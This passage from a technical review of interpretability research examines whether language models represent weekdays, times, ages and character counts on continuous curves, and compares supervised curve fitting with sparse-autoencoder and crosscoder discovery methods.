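Gupta and colleagues tested whether a time such as Monday evening falls between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday ring, as it should if the space between them represented the passing of time. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found that 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

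Within the plane, early times moved activations towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues reported. But the largest shift for a clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If each day covered an equal arc of the circle, with its hours evenly spaced and noon at the centre, 11 p.m. would be more than 20 degrees from noon (own calculation). Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those measured for clock times.

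They then tested whether the model uses these small shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and calculated the average hour the model predicted. If the arc represented time, a halfway move should correspond to about 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes).

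The model could still respond to a change in the time of day. Gupta and colleagues calculated the average difference between late and early times, removed the part that ran along the ring, and moved the activation by the same distance in the remaining direction. This shifted the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. Moving the activation the same distance in a random direction shifted the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

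I find this the clearest of their experiments because it tests a specific hypothesis about what the positions between days on the ring represent, and it includes an intervention that works. The model represents the time of day at the weekday token, but in a direction mostly unrelated to the ring.

### Uncertainty moves activations inward

A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day is right. The smooth shifts in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues found would fit this idea. Gupta and colleagues tested it with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For every pair of days, they varied the adverbs in five steps, from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other.

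As the sentence became less certain, activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius when the sentence gave both days equal weight. The typical angle from the nearest day hardly changed. An even mixture of the two days would have been at an angle midway between them (own calculation).

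Averages can be misleading here. If half the activations are near Monday and half are near Wednesday, their mean is near Tuesday even though no single activation is. Gupta and colleagues therefore examined the two groups separately. When a sentence favoured the second day, 76% to 95% of activations lined up with that day.

The result held across five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, although neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. But Gupta and colleagues measured the activations at the full stop, several words after the days. In ordinary web text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at positions after the weekday, so the full stop may not be where the model stores most of its information about the day. They also did not change these activations, so it is still unknown whether the model treats a point nearer the centre as less certain.

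### Weekdays in ordinary text

The tests of time and uncertainty cover only two possible meanings. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each excerpt is 16 tokens long and ends in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and examined the remaining 32,799 at layer 28.

Gupta and colleagues replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other days of the week to separate the effect of the preceding text from the effect of changing the day. The preceding text could shift, enlarge or shrink the whole ring, but hardly rotated it. Once they subtracted each excerpt's average position, the activations formed seven distinct clusters.

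If some excerpts had expressed a value between two days, the points should have moved around the ring, and subtracting the average would not have removed that movement. The test is therefore good evidence that ordinary text rarely produces points between days. It cannot rule out that unusual sentences do, or meanings that need more than 16 tokens of context.

### How a continuous quantity would differ

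Gupta and colleagues recognise that weekdays are a hard case for continuity. There are only seven, and no English word names a day between Monday and Tuesday, so a model trained on text is unlikely to develop a representation of one. The weekday results are therefore weak evidence about years, distances or colours, where intermediate values occur.

With a continuous quantity, a researcher could fit the curve to some of the values and check whether the others fall on it. If the model represented the quantity continuously, sensitivity should not dip only at the values used to fit the curve. Steering halfway between two known values should produce the value between them, and activations from ordinary text should occur along the whole curve.

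The closest example from Wurgaft and colleagues is the simulated car in a valley, whose position varies continuously. They fitted their curve to average activations across the full range of positions. When they steered along the curve, the network's predicted images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Steering along a straight line produced blurred images and then a sudden jump.

The images are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between distances between activations and distances between outputs. In this experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the output probabilities from an activation's distance to each position's average activation, so some agreement was built in. The network was also much smaller than a language model and had learned only this task.

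Researchers could run a similar test on ages in a language model. Wurgaft and colleagues passed their curve through the average activation for every age from 10 to 100, so they held out no whole-number ages in that range for testing. They could instead fit the curve to every tenth age and then steer towards 47 to test whether it captures the ages in between.

The circle of the year may be even more useful because, although the month names are separate points like the weekdays, a date such as 16 January has a position between them. Repeating the sensitivity test on dates could show whether the model has twelve preferred positions or changes steadily through the year. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a next case.

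## Comparison with unsupervised discovery

Researchers fitted the curves in the steering experiments using the known weekday, month or age in each prompt. Unsupervised methods do not need these labels, but they also depend on human choices. The table shows what a researcher supplies to each method, including Modell's Manifold Probe.

| Method | Choice of inputs | Grouping by label | Order | Closed or open curve | Periods | Full set of distances |
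|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE clustering | broad text | no | no | no | no | no |
| PCA on chosen tokens | yes | optional | no | no | no | no |
| Fourier transform over integers | yes | yes | yes | closed | fixed grid | no |
| Manifold Probe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Helix fit | yes | yes | yes | open | four | no |
| Circular probe | yes | yes | yes | closed | one | yes |
| SMDS | yes | yes | through distances | through distances | through distances | yes |

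The Fourier transform is classed as closed because it treats the first integer in the list as following the last. A helix fit does not fix the distances between labels, because the regression can scale each wave by any amount, whereas a circular probe fixes the position of every label.

### PCA on chosen inputs

PCA does not take labels as input, but someone has to choose the activations it analyses. For example, a researcher who runs it on the tokens "Monday" to "Sunday" has used labels to select the inputs.

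The choice of inputs can determine much of the result. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "They are 37 years old", with 99 different ages. Only the age changed, so the top components from PCA had to describe age, though the shape of the curve is still a finding. In ordinary web text, age would account for a tiny share of the variance, and the top components would almost certainly describe other things.

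Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs much less guidance than fitting curves to labelled activations, since the SAE learns from general text. But a person still chooses the model, the layer, the number of features and the rule for grouping them, and usually decides which plots are interesting.

### Searching for circles with sparse autoencoders

An SAE rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

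$$\hat x = Dz, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of z are zero. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of z is that direction's strength for a given input. A feature is a direction together with its strength.

Engels and colleagues expected a circle to produce many features with similar directions. Two directions are enough to span a plane, but both would then be active at almost every point, which the penalty on active features discourages. With more features, the SAE can spread them around the circle and use only the nearest few at each point.

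Small SAEs behaved this way when Engels and colleagues trained them on points from a circle. In another test, with two circles in perpendicular planes, clustering the directions recovered both circles almost exactly. This case was easy because each point belonged to only one circle and the researchers had set the number of clusters to two.

Their search in language models had three steps:

1. Group features whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
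2. For each group, rebuild the activations from that group's features alone, skipping any activation where none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for a shape.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected plots of roughly 500 of those clusters. It identified three circular arrangements: weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century.

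Mistral 7B had 65,536 features at layer 8, too many for the same algorithm. Engels and colleagues instead linked each feature to the two with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters. Weekdays and months formed circles again, but no other cluster they inspected was as clear.

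Engels and colleagues used labels at the inspection stage of their search. They coloured each plotted point by its token, which let a person see that the days were in order. They also displayed the pair of components that showed each circle best, usually the second and third. Someone looking through hundreds of such plots would probably overlook a loop of items with no familiar order.

Human selection can't explain the calendar order itself, though. The clustering didn't use the calendar, and someone choosing among a few planes would hardly ever find seven days or twelve months in the right order by chance.

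Engels and colleagues also tried scoring the GPT-2 clusters automatically, using two measures of whether a flat cloud of points is truly two-dimensional:

- The separability index measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, using whichever rotation of the axes makes them least related. It is high for a circle, because knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions.
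- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. It is high when the points pile up on a line, as they do if two features are never active together.

The best candidates score high on separability and low on mixture. Out of 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. If the ranking were random, three clusters chosen in advance would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 rankings (own calculation). However, the ranks depend on how one combines the two scores. An alternative ranking put weekdays 8th and years 12th, but months only 105th.

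Eight clusters ranked above the weekday cluster, and Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring ones. The scores can identify an unusual shape but not what it represents.

The search found structure that a fit to a list of day or month names would have missed. In Mistral 7B, the weekday circle had a separate "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday. The month circle included seasons, with "winter" between December and January.

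### Whole curves and local pieces

Bhalla and colleagues asked when an SAE represents a curve in a form that a researcher could recognise. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed set of features S reconstructs every point x on the curve to within a small error ε:

$$\left\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i D_i \right\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here k is the number of dimensions the curve spans, which is 2 for a flat circle and 3 for a simple helix.

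An SAE can also divide the curve into local pieces. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap. In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve. Both can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error isn't enough to tell them apart.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They took eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and made six versions of each. They placed these 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space and added together points from a few shapes at a time. Then they trained SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active features, shattering them with fewer and diluting them with more.

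Capture reportedly peaked with about four active features. This is odd because the test inputs combined four shapes, which should take about ten features on average to capture (own calculation). The clearest groups of features appeared with about 8 to 16 active, which is closer to that estimate.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested these on nine labelled quantities, including colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. For each quantity, they added features one at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step, and measured how well the chosen features reconstructed the curve.

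The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the curve spans. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Their chart averages this result over quantities and designs, so it doesn't show whether some curves came close to capture.

Most of the SAEs had some year features that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. This supports the period of 10 in the number helix, because nobody gave the SAEs a period. Bhalla and colleagues still needed labels to see the pattern, since they had to plot each feature against the year.

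### Why clustering can miss a divided curve

When an SAE splits a curve across several features, those features may not point in similar directions. Suppose an SAE covers a flat circle with seven evenly spaced features. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so the threshold of 0.5 keeps them linked in a ring. With five features, the similarity falls to 0.31 and the ring breaks into five separate features (own calculation). A plot of any one of them shows a point or a short line rather than a circle.

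Redundant features can also break a ring. If three features all respond to Monday, each may have the other two as its two closest neighbours, so no link reaches Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that changing the number of links hardly affected the weekday cluster, but other rings may be less robust.

Clustering by direction can also miss a circle that the SAE has captured perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues prove that certain conditions guarantee capture, one of which is that all pairs of directions have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, that limit is 1/3, which is below the 0.5 that Engels and colleagues required to link two features. The Mistral search by Engels and colleagues was therefore suited to circles that an SAE covers with many closely spaced features, and would have missed a circle that met this condition.

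Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They record each feature as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

The numbers h account for how often each feature is on. The coupling J between two features measures how they are related once the model has accounted for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Grouping features by the absolute value of J can put a Monday feature and a Thursday feature in the same group even if they are never on together. Dilution is the hardest case because it mixes positive and negative couplings within one curve.

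To compare ways of grouping features, they used labels to select the three best features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three sets, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is on when another is, but cosine similarity between feature directions did not. This supports their argument, but nine features chosen with labels are a very small test.

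They then applied the Ising method without labels to an SAE with 32,768 features. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They describe this kind of search as "a workaround, not a solution" and present the new curve as a hypothesis.

Features for specific concepts are rarely active, which makes it hard to tell whether two of them exclude each other. Suppose each is active on one token in 10,000. If they were unrelated, both would be active on only one token in 100 million, so never seeing them together in a million tokens is no evidence of exclusion (own calculation). A researcher could solve this by collecting text that often mentions weekdays, but would then be using labels to choose the inputs.

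### Tracking position in a line of text

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) found the same curve using labelled averages and unsupervised features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The paper examines how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break, although its input tokens come without character counts.

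The test data was ordinary prose with its line breaks removed and new ones added at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R squared of 0.985. The activations can still lie on a curve with a score this high, as with years on a half circle.

To find the curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages. In the first three components, the averages formed a twisting curve similar to a helix.

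The unsupervised features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can read several layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at each character count and found ten whose averages rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active.

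They then rebuilt the activations using only these ten features and averaged the results by count. The rebuilt curve closely followed the curve of ordinary averages, with slight kinks near the ten directions.

I find this agreement convincing, though the two curves aren't fully independent. Gurnee and colleagues used the character count to choose ten features out of 10 million, and again to average the reconstructed activations. But the crosscoder learned its features without those labels, and they didn't adjust the features to fit the curve. They therefore had much less freedom to force a match than a regression would have given them.

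The model also uses the curve. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model started a new line. Removing that part substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break.

Sines and cosines explained at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most that any set of that size can. Fixed waves don't capture how the features cover wider ranges at higher counts.

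The ten directions also illustrate the difficulty with cosine similarity, which doesn't simply fall with distance along the curve. It is positive for nearby directions, negative for those further apart, and positive again for those further apart still.

The researchers who found the curve began with probes and activation patching and made little progress. They had not realised that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks, and they had designed their first probes to find a straight line. They then used the unsupervised features to identify the right quantities.

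However, the features were confusing at first. Dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and reading examples of text that activated them didn't show how they differed. Testing them on text with known character counts made the differences clear.

The division of the curve among ten features was fairly stable in this case, since crosscoders of different sizes learned features that covered similar ranges. But some features split further, including three that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters and were active at different line widths.

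### What each approach can miss

A supervised fit can find structure that accounts for almost none of the variance, such as the penalized birth-year direction in Llama-2-7B. An SAE gains very little from learning such a direction, because it is trained to reduce the total error. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues analysed left between 4% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could easily include faint curves.

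A fit also gives testable predictions, such as where a held-out integer should lie, while a striking plot gives none until someone says what its axes mean.

A supervised fit can't discover a quantity that nobody thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues had a capable model, the right layers and standard tools, but made no progress with the wrong labels. Fixing the shape in advance also limits the fit, which is one reason PCA could outperform the number helix on some tasks.

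Unsupervised methods also build in assumptions. In the weekday experiments of Bhalla and colleagues, an SAE that keeps only the strongest features divided the space into angular sectors, while one that penalizes the features' total strength divided it along straight boundaries. They found that individual directions matched poorly across SAEs, but the features' behavior along a given curve matched much better. I would therefore trust a shape that recurs across several SAEs much more than the boundaries of any one feature.

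### Discovery first, then fitting

A researcher can use an unsupervised search to find a candidate quantity and subspace, then use labels to test whether a shape fits the activations there. Engels and colleagues did this with the weekday circle in Mistral 7B. Their SAE was trained on over a billion tokens of general text. They projected the activations from their weekday arithmetic prompts onto the plane that they had found by clustering, then fitted a circular probe to the two coordinates.

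Patching with this probe at layer 8 gave a score of −2.01, slightly worse than the −2.58 for the probe fitted to five principal components (lower is better). But the test is stricter, because a fit to seven days in random order has an average R squared of only 0.33 with two coordinates, compared with 0.83 with five (own calculation). The true average for this plane is slightly higher than 0.33, because Engels and colleagues chose the plane partly for how clearly it showed a circle.

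Using separate data for discovery and fitting matters because chance patterns in a particular set of activations may make a cluster stand out. A fit to the same activations will include those patterns and look better than it should. The patterns are unlikely to recur in activations from new prompts.

A researcher would group the features using one body of text and read examples from it to guess what the grouped features represent. Before creating new prompts, the researcher would write down the label, the shape and the score that would count as failure. The label would vary independently of everything else in the new prompts, and the researcher would fit the shape to the activations for some label values and test it on the rest. An intervention on a third set of prompts could show whether the model uses the fitted shape.

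Labels can also be used before unsupervised discovery, to remove known structure from the activations. Engels and colleagues tried this at the last token of the weekday questions, where PCA showed no obvious circle for the answer. They regressed Mistral 7B's layer 25 activations on the starting day and the number of days to add, fitting a separate unconstrained vector for each possible value. PCA on the residuals then showed a clear circle of answers.

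The subtraction did not guarantee this circle, because with seven starting days and seven durations, 36 independent patterns were still possible, and only six of those depend on the answer alone (own calculation). But the regression and the plot used the same 49 prompts, so repeating the analysis with differently worded questions would be a useful check.
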